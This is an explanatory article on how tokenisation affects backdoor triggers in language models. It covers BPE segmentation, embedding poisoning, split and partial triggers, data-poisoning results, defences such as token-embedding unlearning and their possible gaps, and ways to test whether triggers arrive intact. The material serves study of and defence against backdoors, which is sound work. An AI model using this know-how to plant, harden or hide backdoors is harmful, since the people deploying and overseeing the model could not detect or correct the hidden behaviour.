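# How tokenisation affects trained triggers in language models, as a weakness and as a defence

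## How text becomes tokens and what a trained trigger is

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, single characters or bytes. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number, its token id. The model receives only the ids, not the letters, so a phrase that looks the same on a screen can reach it as one id or several, depending on how the tokeniser cut the text. The difference is often small for ordinary reading, but it can matter a good deal when someone has trained the model to react to a particular phrase, because the training tied the reaction to ids, while people discussing the phrase see letters.

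### From letters to ids

A tokeniser works from a fixed list of tokens called the vocabulary. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) gives a count of 151,645 entries for Qwen-2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each token's id selects one row of a large table inside the model. That row is the token's embedding, the list of learned numbers that represents the token at the model's input. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per row, this table and a second one of the same size at the model's output together hold about 820 million numbers, according to the university course notes *Chapter 42*.

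Token ids are only labels. The id for the token "redfox" doesn't encode that the word has six letters or that it is related to "red", so the model can learn these facts only from training.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the usual way to build a vocabulary. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, borrowed it from data compression so that translation models could handle rare words. BPE starts with single characters as tokens, counts every pair of adjacent tokens in a large body of text, joins the most common pair into a new token, and counts again. Each round adds one token to the vocabulary and one entry to an ordered list of merges. To split a new text, the tokeniser breaks it into single characters and applies the merges in that order. From the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", Sennrich and colleagues obtain merges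 that split "lower", which is not one of the four, into "low" and "er".

A smaller example is enough to explain the rest of the subject. Its vocabulary has all single characters plus five merges, in this order: r+e, re+d, f+o, fo+x, red+fox. The table shows how the merges apply to three spellings, with ␣ for the space character.

| After the merge | redfox | Redfox | red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | r e d f o x | R e d f o x | r e d ␣ f o x |
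| r+e | re d f o x | R e d f o x | re d ␣ f o x |
| re+d | red f o x | R e d f o x | red ␣ f o x |
| f+o | red fo x | R e d fo x | red ␣ fo x |
| fo+x | red fox | R e d fox | red ␣ fox |
| red+fox | redfox | R e d fox | red ␣ fox |

"redfox" becomes one token, but "Redfox" becomes four because capital R is a different character from r. The first merge doesn't apply, so "red" never forms and the last merge can't join it to "fox". In "red fox", both words form, but the space between them prevents the last merge.

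### Canonical and alternative segmentations

A segmentation is one way of cutting a text into tokens from the vocabulary. The tokeniser turns "redfox" into a single token, but the vocabulary allows other segmentations. The letters of "red" can appear as red, re + d, or r + e + d, and "fox" also has three versions. These give nine combinations, and the whole-word token brings the total to ten. The segmentation that the tokeniser produces is called canonical, and the other nine are called alternative segmentations. All ten decode to exactly the same text because decoding only joins the tokens together.

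In the notation of Meister, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *LangMAP*, the set of segmentations of a string *s* with vocabulary *V* is

$$\mathcal{T}_V(s)=\{v\in V^*: g(v)=s\},$$

where *g* is the decoding function, *V\** is the set of all token sequences, and the tokeniser *h* picks one member, *h(s)*. A text of *n* letters has *n* − 1 gaps, and each gap either has a cut or has none, so no vocabulary can allow more than 2^(n−1) segmentations. For six letters the ceiling is 32. The toy vocabulary reaches only ten because it lacks tokens such as "ed" or "dfo".

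Real vocabularies are richer, and the number of possible segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text. Meta's Llama 3 tokeniser splits "penguin" into p + enguin, though peng + uin is just as valid (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) gives five different sequences of token ids for "Hello World", including [13586, 137, 255] and [320, 7363, 255]. A translation model treats these as completely different inputs.

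Different segmentations of a text can still carry the same meaning for a model. Geh and colleagues put 15 multiple-choice questions to three small open models, sampling 128 segmentations at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell smoothly as the distance grew, and segmentations close to the canonical one reduced it only slightly. The test was small, but it gives reason to ask whether a trained reaction to a phrase also carries over to other segmentations, or only the meaning does.

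### Other tokenisers, and what happens before the merging

The same vocabulary can split a word in different ways, depending on the method used to apply it. Sawada and Goyal illustrate this with the word "quantize". Replaying the merges gives qu + an + tize, repeatedly taking the longest known token from the left gives quanti + z + e, and using the fewest tokens possible gives quant + ize.

WordPiece, the tokeniser of the older model BERT, follows the longest-from-the-left rule, which *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) sets out formally. In training, it chooses merges by likelihood, whereas BPE chooses them by frequency. Unigram, which Kudo introduced, works in the opposite direction. It starts with far too many tokens and repeatedly removes the least useful, as the history *Between words and characters* (2021) recounts. Each remaining token has a probability, and the canonical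 segmentation is the one whose token probabilities have the highest product. Suppose "red" and "fox" each have a probability of 1 in 100 and "redfox" has 1 in 20,000. The product for the pair is 1 in 10,000, so Unigram splits "redfox" into two tokens where BPE would produce one.

The order of BPE's merges can also prevent a tokeniser from splitting a word sensibly. Meister and colleagues give the example of the German word "Rathaus" (city hall), made of "Rat" and "haus". A tokeniser that learned mostly from English text merges "t" and "h" very early, because "th" is so common in English. This merge joins the end of "Rat" to the start of "haus", so neither half can form a token, even if the vocabulary contains both.

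Most tokenisers also split the text at spaces before merging starts, and no merge may cross these boundaries, so "red fox" never becomes one token, however often it occurs in the training text. In the toy example the space is separate, but real tokenisers commonly attach it to the following word, so "fox" at the start of a text and "fox" after a space have different ids. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *LiteToken* that a few recent designs, including SuperBPE and BoundlessBPE, drop the restriction and learn tokens that span several words.

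Some tokenisers change the text before merging begins. Hugging Face's *Components*, a documentation page for a widely used tokeniser library, lists lower-casing and Unicode normalisation (which converts different encodings of the same character to one form) as typical steps. Lower-casing would turn "Redfox" into "redfox", so both spellings would produce the same single id.

Even two BPE tokenisers can split the same text differently. Sun and colleagues describe how tiktoken, OpenAI's version, stores the result of each merge but not the pair that produced it. If training built the token "abcd" from ab + cd, a strict tokeniser can form it only from that pair, while tiktoken can also form it from a + bcd. Finding out which tokens a model receives for a phrase therefore requires running the phrase through the exact tokeniser used with that model.

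### Triggers and backdoors

A trigger is an input pattern that training has linked to a particular behaviour. When someone plants the behaviour and hides it, the result is a backdoor. In its glossary, the US standards institute NIST defines a *backdoor pattern* as a transformation of a data sample, or an insertion into it, that causes behaviour chosen by an adversary. It defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* as tampering with a model so that it responds to the pattern in this way.

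Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the same idea as a conditional policy, meaning a rule with two branches:

$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p_t(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\ p_b(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger. The model draws its output from the baseline distribution *p_b* when the trigger is absent and from the target distribution *p_t* when it is present. The target can be one fixed sentence or a range of outputs. In one of the team's test cases, a five-token trigger makes the model print the same hostile sentence every time. In another, an eight-token trigger makes it write insecure code, which can take many forms.

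The usual measure of a trigger is the activation rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained behaviour appears. Papers on backdoors call it the attack success rate. It means little without the rate for prompts that lack the trigger, because a model might write insecure code half the time anyway. An incomplete or altered version of the trigger may also set off the behaviour. Such a version is a partial trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "fuzzy" trigger.

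The condition *T* ∈ *x* is ambiguous, and most of what follows about tokenisation depends on how it is read. All ten segmentations of "redfox" contain the trigger if *T* is a string of letters, but only one does if *T* is the id of the token "redfox". The two readings can give different results even when nobody has tampered with the ids. For example, "Rathaus" contains the letters of the trigger "Rat", but the English-heavy tokeniser described above does not produce the token "Rat" from it. A model is normally trained only on canonical segmentations, so the training data do not determine how it will treat the others, and one has to test its behaviour on them.

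When a trigger spans several tokens, the model might learn to react to the whole sequence or to only one conspicuous token. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), for example, uses the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which its tokeniser splits into Qu, artz, ledger and a colon. The same experiments also train the model to behave honestly on decoys, which are phrases that share some of the trigger's wording. The decoys are meant to expose detection methods that merely notice an unusual prefix, but they also discourage the model from reacting to the shared words alone.

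The definition also covers triggers trained without malicious intent. For example, a developer who trains a model to give terse answers whenever a certain keyword appears will run into the same problem if the keyword is tokenised differently.

### Refusals as trained responses

Safety training also fits the formula if "*x* is a harmful request" replaces *T* ∈ *x* and *p_t* is a distribution over refusals. Geh and colleagues describe it as moving probability from harmful answers towards harmless ones. They argue that the shift centres on the canonical segmentation of the request, because the training examples contain only that segmentation.

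The comparison between backdoors and refusals has limits. A backdoor usually responds to one phrase, while a refusal has to cover a wide class of requests in any wording, and developers train on varied examples so that it generalises. Refusals should therefore survive a change of tokens better than a reaction to a single rare phrase does. Both can still be tested in the same way, by holding the request fixed, changing how it reaches the model, and checking whether the trained response still appears.

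*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a backdoor whose only effect is to remove the model's refusal. The researchers compare the backdoored model with a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Both models then answer 100 prompts containing the trigger, and the researchers look for words that the backdoored model uses less often than the control. They need the control because training on an odd phrase could by itself change a model's answers.

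### Three ways to change the tokens

Papers often conflate three changes that alter the token ids a model receives. These changes differ in what stays fixed and who can make them.

| Change | What a person sees | Tokeniser | Tokens that reach the model | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, other ids | redfox | unchanged but bypassed | for example red, fox | someone who can feed ids to the model directly |
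| Edited text | Redfox | unchanged | R, e, d, fox | anyone who can type a prompt |
| Changed tokeniser | redfox | altered, for example by deleting r+e | r, e, d, fox | someone who controls the tokeniser's files |

The cleanest way to test the effect of segmentation is to give a model the same text as different token ids. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares only segmentations that decode to an identical string, so any difference in the output comes from the segmentation. Users of a hosted service that accepts only text can't choose the segmentation directly, but anyone running an open model on their own machine can.

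Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) show in *The Tokens Remember* that the effect can be large. In models where a targeted edit had replaced or suppressed a fact, 38.6% of the alternative segmentations they tried brought the old answer back. That figure should not be applied to triggers, because these edits change only a small, chosen part of the model. The same researchers report that fine-tuning (further training on examples), the usual way to plant a backdoor, is more robust to alternative segmentations.

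**Edited text.** Editing a text changes both its letters and its token ids, but the number of letters changed is a poor guide to how many ids change. In the toy tokeniser, "Redfox" shares no id with "redfox", although only one letter differs. "redfoxy" also differs by one letter, but it is split into redfox + y and so keeps the original id. A misspelling can also introduce tokens the model has barely been trained on. Sun and colleagues find leftovers such as "includ" in Qwen's vocabulary. These were intermediate steps in building tokens for "include" and related words, and they now appear mainly in unusual cases such as misspelt words.

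If "Redfox" fails to trigger a behaviour trained on "redfox", the cause may be the capital letter or the way the tokeniser splits the word. Feeding the model the ids for r, e, d, fox helps to distinguish the two, because that sequence keeps the original spelling and differs from the canonical tokenisation of "Redfox" only in its first id.

Someone can change the tokeniser by altering the merge list or the cutting rule, while leaving the model's weights alone. In the toy example, deleting the merge r+e also makes "red" and "redfox" unreachable, because both depend on it. (Some programs look up the whole word in the vocabulary before they try any merges, and these would still find "redfox".) The model may then receive the same ids that a person could have fed it by hand, but the deletion also affects every other text in which r+e used to apply.

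Sawada and Goyal tested how well a model tolerates changes to the way its text is split. When they shuffled the merge list of Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.656 to 0.617. On open-ended writing, a score for closeness to human text fell much further, from 0.904 to 0.245. Splitting rules designed to produce few tokens did little damage. An exam score can therefore look nearly normal while much of the text reaches the model in unfamiliar pieces. Since such exams contain no triggers, the score also doesn't show whether a trained trigger still works.

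## What the model learns from a one-token trigger and from a split one

A single-token trigger reaches the model as one id, which selects one row of the embedding table. If the tokeniser splits the trigger, no single id stands for it, and the model has to combine information from several positions to distinguish the trigger from other texts that contain the same pieces. The model therefore learns different things in the two cases, and the resulting behaviours may react differently when the tokens change.

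### One token and its row in the embedding table

BPE turns the toy trigger "redfox" into one token. During training, a token's input embedding, which is its row in the embedding matrix, changes only when the token occurs in a text. If "redfox" hardly occurs outside the poisoned examples, nearly every adjustment to its row comes from an example that trains the planted behaviour. Training can then move the row in whatever direction makes the later layers produce that behaviour. This doesn't affect the model's answers to texts without the token, because they don't use that row.

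Embedding poisoning, an attack from 2021, relies on this alone. The attacker edits the vector of one word and leaves every other weight as it was. For such a backdoor, the effect of segmentation follows from arithmetic. An input without the edited id passes through the same numbers as in the clean model, so it must give the same output. Feeding the model red + fox instead of redfox would switch the backdoor off completely, although the text is identical. (Some models share one table between input and output, and there the edit could also change how readily the model writes the word.)

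Planting a backdoor by training on poisoned examples is messier because it can change all the weights. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how far this training moves the embeddings of a trigger's tokens. They poisoned a tenth of SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, with four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a writing style and a sentence structure. For each kind, they trained BERT twice, once adjusting only the embedding table and once adjusting all the weights.

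In both runs the embeddings of trigger tokens moved further than those of other tokens. With rare words as the trigger, the difference was almost 0.1 (in Euclidean distance) when only the embeddings could change, but about 0.01 when all the weights could. So training stores the backdoor in the embeddings when it can change nothing else, but in ordinary training, where all the weights can change, much of the learning seems to happen in other layers. Frequency alone doesn't explain the movement, because the embeddings moved less when the researchers inserted the same tokens just as often but kept the labels correct.

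Their defence uses the embeddings-only run as a detector. It makes three passes over the training data and flags the tokens whose embeddings move furthest. The second pass leaves out the layers between the embedding table and the classifier, and the third also deletes the tokens that the second flagged, so that less conspicuous ones can come to light. The defence then overwrites part of each flagged embedding:

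$$\varepsilon^{c}_i(t)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon'_i(t) & \text{if } |\varepsilon'_i(t)-\varepsilon_i(t)|<\bar d\\ \varepsilon'_i(p) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here ε_i(t) is the *i*-th number in the embedding of token *t* before training, ε′_i(t) is the same number afterwards, and *d̄* is the average distance that embeddings in the table moved. The padding token, *p*, is a filler that software adds to make texts equal in length. The method keeps numbers that changed little and replaces those that changed a lot with the corresponding numbers from the padding token's embedding. A short round of training on clean data follows.

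On SST-2, this cut the activation rate from 100% to 6.0% for rare words and to 5.5% for the fixed sentence, while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. It worked less well against the sentence-structure trigger, whose activation rate fell from 90.5% to 24.4%. This is probably because no particular token makes up such a trigger, although conjunctions such as "when" and "if" recur in the poisoned sentences.

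For the fixed-sentence trigger, Jiang and colleagues compared ways of overwriting the embeddings of the trigger's tokens. Restoring the embeddings from before the poisoned training left the activation rate at 99.9%, while using the padding token's values cut it to 4.9%. Because the backdoor still works with the earlier embeddings, it can't depend on the changes that training made to them. The later layers must have learned to respond to the trigger's tokens as the pre-trained model already represented them. The padding values probably suppress the backdoor by making the tokens unrecognisable.

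Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, had already reached a similar view by swapping parts between two models. Their attack targets the special token that BERT places at the start of every input. Classifiers use this token's output vector as a summary of the text. The attack trains the model to produce a fixed summary vector for each trigger, so any classifier later built on the model receives nearly the same input whenever that trigger is present.

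The researchers joined the embedding table of a clean BERT to the later layers of the backdoored one and ran 200 texts with triggers through the combined model. Its output pointed in the same direction as the full backdoored model's, with a cosine similarity of 1.00. The opposite combination, backdoored embeddings with clean later layers, gave −0.02, or almost no similarity.

Both results come from models whose later layers could also change during training, and the fixed sentence consists of several common words. A single rare token might behave differently, since its embedding row can change more freely. Still, the results suggest that after ordinary training the embedding mainly identifies the trigger, and the later layers produce the behaviour. If so, a different segmentation can still work when the early layers turn its tokens into an internal state close to the one the later layers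 learned to respond to.

By the same reasoning, the defence may have a gap. It overwrites the rows of tokens that occur in the training data, but a different segmentation of the trigger uses other rows, which the defence may not have changed.

### Several tokens and the layers that combine them

Suppose now that the tokeniser splits the trigger into red and fox. Both tokens also occur apart, so a reaction to either one alone would misfire on ordinary texts. The simplest rule gives each token a weight, adds the weights up and activates the behaviour above some threshold *θ*:

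$$w_{\text{red}}+w_{\text{fox}}>\theta.$$

This rule can require both tokens, but it ignores their order and distance, so a text about a red car and a fox would also satisfy it. To react to the sequence, the model has to move information from one position to another. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, do this with attention, which lets the state at one position take in a weighted mixture of the states at others. The state at "fox" can then include the fact that "red" came just before it, and a later layer can respond to that.

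One of the triggers Shen and colleagues use with BERT is the meaningless string "uw", which BERT's tokeniser splits into u and ##w (the hashes mark a piece that continues a word). From the seventh layer of the backdoored model on, the summary token puts much of its attention weight on u and very little on ##w. Yet when the researchers inserted u alone, the planted output never appeared, however often they repeated the letter.

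The attention weights suggest an explanation. In the first three layers, u puts weight on ##w, so the state at u probably takes in its neighbour before the summary token draws on it. This evidence comes from one trigger in one sentence, and attention weights only show where information could flow. The insertion test is stronger evidence because it shows directly that the model needs both pieces. In BERT, u can draw on ##w because every position can draw on positions to its right. Models that generate text from left to right don't allow this, so the information has to collect at the later pieces.

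*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gaperon-8B, a French-English model with 32 layers, combines the tokens of a split trigger. The model's developers planted this harmless trigger during its original training. The trigger is three Latin words, each split into three tokens, and it makes the model switch from English to French.

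Their main tool was activation patching, which needs three runs of the model. The clean run contains the trigger and leads to French. In the corrupted run, random noise replaces the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, and the output normally no longer favours French. The third run repeats the corrupted one but copies in the clean run's internal state at one place. If the output moves back towards French, that place carried the signal. The researchers take the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, call the difference *LD*, and compute

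$$\text{Recovery}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupt}}}\times 100\%.$$

With typical values of 5.5 for the clean run and −0.9 for the corrupted one, a patch that brings *LD* to 2.3 recovers 50%.

The researchers applied the patch at the position of the trigger's last token, one layer at a time. Recovery is near zero in the first layers and then climbs smoothly between layers 3 and 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. The information from the nine tokens therefore gathers at the last position over several layers. No single attention head (one of 32 parallel attention units in each layer) accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%. In the last layers, from layer 28 on, corrupting the first eight positions of the trigger had hardly any effect, while corrupting the ninth removed the French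 output entirely.

The layer numbers are approximate. Replacing the trigger's embeddings with those of common English words, instead of noise, raised the recovery from patching at layer 3 from 1% to 47%. Another test, which blocked attention to the trigger's tokens in some layers, suggests that the model still uses them as late as layer 17. The results also cover only one trigger in one model. Gaperon-8B has a trigger for German too, but its German is too weak for the same analysis to work.

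By the last layers, the output depends on the combined signal and no longer on the trigger's separate tokens. Any other set of tokens, including a different segmentation of the trigger, would therefore have the same effect if it produced the same signal at the last position.

### How much of a split trigger is enough

If one conspicuous piece of a split trigger predicts the planted behaviour well enough in the training data, the model does as well on that data by reacting to that piece alone as by reacting to the whole trigger.

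Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part of a trigger can activate a backdoor. Their five-token trigger, a capitalised word between two vertical bars, makes the models output a hostile sentence. They drew 100 random subsets of its tokens for each size, from no tokens to all five, and measured the activation rate on prompts that were not in the training data. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest of the models, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B had high activation rates, especially with three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

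The vertical bar alone was enough to activate gemma, so the model's average obscures a difference between tokens. If each bar is its own token, a single token picked at random from the trigger will be a bar two times out of five, which would account for most of the average. A trigger like this should still work under almost any new segmentation of the word between the bars, but only because the model has learned to react to a punctuation mark.

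Removing tokens from a trigger leaves the others with the ids they had in training, whereas splitting the text differently keeps all the letters but changes the ids. A model may therefore respond to a trigger with tokens missing but not to the same text split into unfamiliar tokens.

In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report figures for a trigger of two whole words. They trained Llama 3.2-3B to misclassify texts that contain the name "James Bond".

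| Words in the test text | Activation rate |
|---|---|
| James Bond | 86.8% |
| James | 42.7% |
| Bond | 40.8% |
| a name absent from the poisoned examples | about 20% |

Each word has some effect on its own, but the pair has a larger effect than the two added together. By a rough calculation, two independent effects of this size would raise the rate from 20% to about 67% if added on the log-odds scale, which keeps the rate from exceeding 100%. The actual rate is nearly 87%, so the model has probably learned something about the combination as well. Reversing the two words also lowers the rate considerably, which would not happen if the model only added a weight for each word.

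Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that similar words also work, though less well. "Jim" can replace "James", and even "Bind" can replace "Bond", because their embeddings are close. When they poisoned the data with several more names close to "James Bond" in embedding space, the success rate of "James" alone rose from 42.7% to 70.9%. With more distant names it was 43.0%. This is weak evidence that a trigger may work less well when it is segmented differently, since the embedding of a fragment such as "Jam" may not be close to that of "James".

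A model can also learn a single piece as the trigger when the poisoned examples use different words that share it. Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, used this against an English-to-German translation model. They trained the model to insert an insulting word whenever the surname Brunson, Watson or Jackson appeared. The model's BPE tokeniser splits each of these names into a front part and "son". They then looked for words outside the poisoned data that contain the piece "son" and also produce the insult.

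| Names poisoned | Examples per name | New triggers | Average activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 90.3% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 91.6% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 12 | 83.2% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 51 | 81.8% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 58 | 79.9% |

With one name, no new triggers appeared, even with 10,000 examples. The model had apparently tied the behaviour to the full combination of pieces. With three names, "son" was the only piece the poisoned examples shared, and the behaviour spread to made-up words such as "cyson" and "relaxson". These new triggers worked less reliably than the trained ones, so the average falls as their number grows. Translation quality hardly changed, so an ordinary evaluation wouldn't have exposed the backdoor.

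The trigger here is the token "son", not the letters. A common word such as "person" usually has its own token, so it doesn't contain the token "son", much as "Rathaus" didn't contain the token "Rat". A tokeniser with a single token for "Watson" would remove the token "son" from one of the trained names. Chen and colleagues did not swap tokenisers, so this is a prediction, but it follows from how BPE works.

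Training can instead make the model learn the whole trigger, for example with the decoys described earlier. Jiang and colleagues used a similar method to harden a trigger against their own defence, training on parts of the trigger so that the model had to learn the entire sequence. The defence still reduced the activation rate to 7.2%. A reaction to the whole sequence evidently still depends on the embeddings of individual tokens, and it may be more fragile than a reaction to one piece because changing any token can break it.

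### Whether the number of tokens matters

If a trigger split into more tokens takes more steps to recognise, it might also be harder to learn. Shen and colleagues tested this with nine long English words that BERT's tokeniser splits into one to nine tokens. "Instrumentalist" is one token, and "antidisestablishmentarianism" is eight. They trained a backdoored model on these triggers and then fine-tuned it to classify Amazon reviews or Twitter posts. They counted how many times, on average, they had to insert a trigger into a text before the classification flipped, so a lower number means a stronger trigger.

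| Tokens in the trigger | Insertions needed, Amazon | Insertions needed, Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 2.97 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| 7 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.94 | 2.90 |

The researchers see no clear relationship between the two quantities, which is consistent with the correlations of −0.05 for Amazon and −0.02 for Twitter. However, with only nine words, a true correlation of 0.6 in either direction would still be compatible with these numbers.

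The comparison also confounds the token count with the word's meaning, its frequency and the particular pieces it contains, because each row is a different word. In the attack's standard set-up, each trigger also has its own target vector, and Shen and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that the choice of vector affects a trigger's strength more than the choice of word does. Results also vary when training is repeated. The trigger "Don Quixote" needed 1.00 insertions on Amazon reviews in one of their models and 1.98 in another, a larger gap than most in the table.

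Another of their experiments allows a slightly fairer comparison, because it uses short meaningless strings, including three two-letter strings that are one token each and three that are two tokens each. On Amazon reviews, the one-token strings needed 2.42 insertions on average and the split ones 2.10. On Twitter, the averages were 3.16 and 1.45. If anything, the split strings worked better, though with three strings on each side that may well be chance. The results don't support the idea that splitting makes a trigger weak.

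These tests show that a model can learn a trigger split into several tokens about as readily as a one-token trigger. They don't show whether a trigger learned in one segmentation works in another, because the tokeniser split each word the same way in training and testing.

### Words rebuilt from their pieces

The way models process ordinary text gives some reason to expect that a trigger learned under one segmentation will also work under another. Kaplan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the early layers of a language model rebuild words from their pieces, so that the internal state at the last piece represents the whole word. Suppose a model has learned a planted behaviour from the single token "redfox" and then receives "red" + "fox". If its early layers produce nearly the same state at "fox" as they would at "redfox", the later layers should respond in the same way.

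A trigger trained as one token can still work when split into several if two conditions hold. First, the model must already have learned the word well enough to rebuild it from its pieces, which is more likely for a common name than for a random string that occurs only in poisoned data. Second, the trained reaction must depend on the rebuilt state rather than on the raw embedding. Embedding poisoning fails the second condition because it ties the reaction to the raw embedding. Very narrow edits to a model's weights may also fail it, which would fit the weakness that Baser and colleagues found in targeted edits.

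The Gaperon trigger provides some indirect evidence. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged its three words, here called A, B and C, but kept the order of the tokens within each word.

| Order of the words | Activation rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (as trained) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Only the full reversal, C B A, makes the trigger much less effective. The final token can't be the reason, because B C A ends in the same token and works almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that the reversal puts the words in positions that conflict with the patterns later attention heads have learned.

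Next they shuffled all nine tokens at random, across word boundaries. The model favoured French on only 12% of these prompts, against 98% with the intact trigger. Unlike the measure in the table, this one compares the scores of French and English tokens at the end of the prompt. The median score difference was −0.5, close to the −0.7 for prompts without a trigger. The shuffled trigger contained the same nine token ids, so the model was not just counting tokens.

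Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a two-stage process. Early attention heads appear to build each word from its tokens, which requires the right order, and then add the three words together, for which order hardly matters. This agrees well with Kaplan's account, but a simpler explanation also fits the data. Rearranging whole words preserves all six pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the words, while randomly shuffling the tokens preserves fewer than one on average. A model that had only memorised those pairs would therefore also pass the test with rearranged words and fail the one with shuffled tokens.

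If the model rebuilds the words, the trigger could still work when they are segmented differently, but if it relies on memorised pairs, the trigger should fail because a new segmentation would replace most of those pairs. Shuffling the ids can't distinguish these two possibilities, because it changes only their order.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) come closer to changing the token ids in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They used three existing methods to plant backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that a trigger makes the model answer harmful questions. For each method, they made ten substitute triggers using rules that split by syllables or character counts. They report that the substitutes also produce harmful answers, and conclude that a trigger's influence is "largely invariant to its specific surface form".

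That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support. A substitute typed into a prompt produces new tokens only if it differs from the original by at least a letter or a space, so the test changes the text and the tokens together. The backdoors were also fairly weak. At the start of the prompt, the original triggers succeeded on 38% to 70% of 50 test questions, depending on the model and the method. In Llama-2, one trigger's success rate fell from 66% at the start of the prompt to 18% at the end, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that position makes little difference.

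The harmful answers may also come from a general weakening of the model's refusals, which training on harmful answers can cause. In that case, the model might respond the same way to many other odd strings, or to prompts without one. Telling the two explanations apart requires a baseline with unrelated words, like the absent name in the Llama 3.2-3B experiment.

There appears to be no published experiment that trains a trigger on one segmentation and tests it on another while keeping the text the same. Existing results make it plausible that a trigger still works when split differently, if it is a familiar word and the model learned the behaviour through ordinary training. They rule this out for embedding poisoning. For most triggers, whether a different segmentation works, such as red + fox instead of redfox, still has to be tested in each model.

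## Testing whether a known trigger still works when its tokens change

A trigger may fail a test because the trained behaviour depends on the tokens that changed, because the trigger never reached the model, or because the model could not process the altered input correctly. To tell these causes apart, the tester first logs the token ids the model receives, then compares several versions of the trigger with controls. A tester who can also train models can run a matched experiment that changes only the segmentation.

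### Confirming that the trigger arrived

Other software usually processes the text in a test script before it reaches the model, so the tester should save the final list of token ids for every prompt, just before it enters the model, and look for the trigger there. If the list contains the trigger's ids from training, side by side and in order, the trigger arrived intact. If the ids differ but still decode to the trigger's text, the segmentation has changed, whether or not the tester intended it. If the text is missing too, the prompt does not test the trigger.

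Small differences in how a trigger is written can change its token ids. A trigger trained in the middle of sentences may include a leading space. At the start of a prompt, it loses that space and may also gain a capital letter. An "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical but get different ids unless the tokeniser normalises them.

Neighbouring punctuation can also change a trigger's tokens, since many tokenisers merge adjacent marks. In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the end of a punctuation mark in Python code fell inside a longer token 68% of the time with Llama 3's tokeniser and 25% of the time with Gemma's. A trigger that ends in a colon may therefore lose its last token when a bracket follows.

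The chat template adds special tokens and often line breaks around each message, which changes the text around the trigger. Some tokenisers also convert text that imitates a special token into the real one. The template can also move the trigger. For example, Gemma 3's template has no separate place for a system message (the developer's standing instructions), so it puts that text into the user's first turn.

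Long inputs carry a bigger risk, because software may cut them to fit a limit. In July 2026 a researcher reported 916,200 trials measuring how often a planted string survives such processing. The trials used the tokenisers and templates of four small open models, conversations and long documents from four sources, and limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The test software looked for the string in the raw messages, after old messages were removed or summarised, after the template was applied, and in the final token ids. Half the trials contained no planted string, and the test software never reported one in those.

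| How the software shortened the input | Position of the trigger | Trials in which it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| kept only the last tokens | front | 21% |
| kept only the last tokens | end | 94% |
| kept only recent messages | front | 33% |
| kept only recent messages | middle | 55% |
| kept only the first tokens | system message | 97% |

Without shortening, practically every trigger arrived, except some of those in the output of a tool, such as a search result.

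The percentages depend on the limits, which are low by current standards, so a service that accepts longer inputs should lose fewer triggers. The experiment didn't run a backdoored model, so it can't show how many published results contain this error. It measured how often the trigger was lost, not how often it arrived complete but split into different tokens.

### The prompt boundary problem

Cutting a text in two can change its tokens even if no letter is lost. In the toy tokeniser, "redfox" is one token, but tokenising "red" and "fox" separately and joining the lists gives two. In general, two pieces of text *a* and *b* are safe to tokenise separately only if

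$$\text{encode}(a+b)=\text{encode}(a)+\text{encode}(b),$$

where the plus sign joins texts on the left and lists of ids on the right. Test software that keeps a ready-made list of ids for the trigger and pastes it into each prompt can break this condition without any warning.

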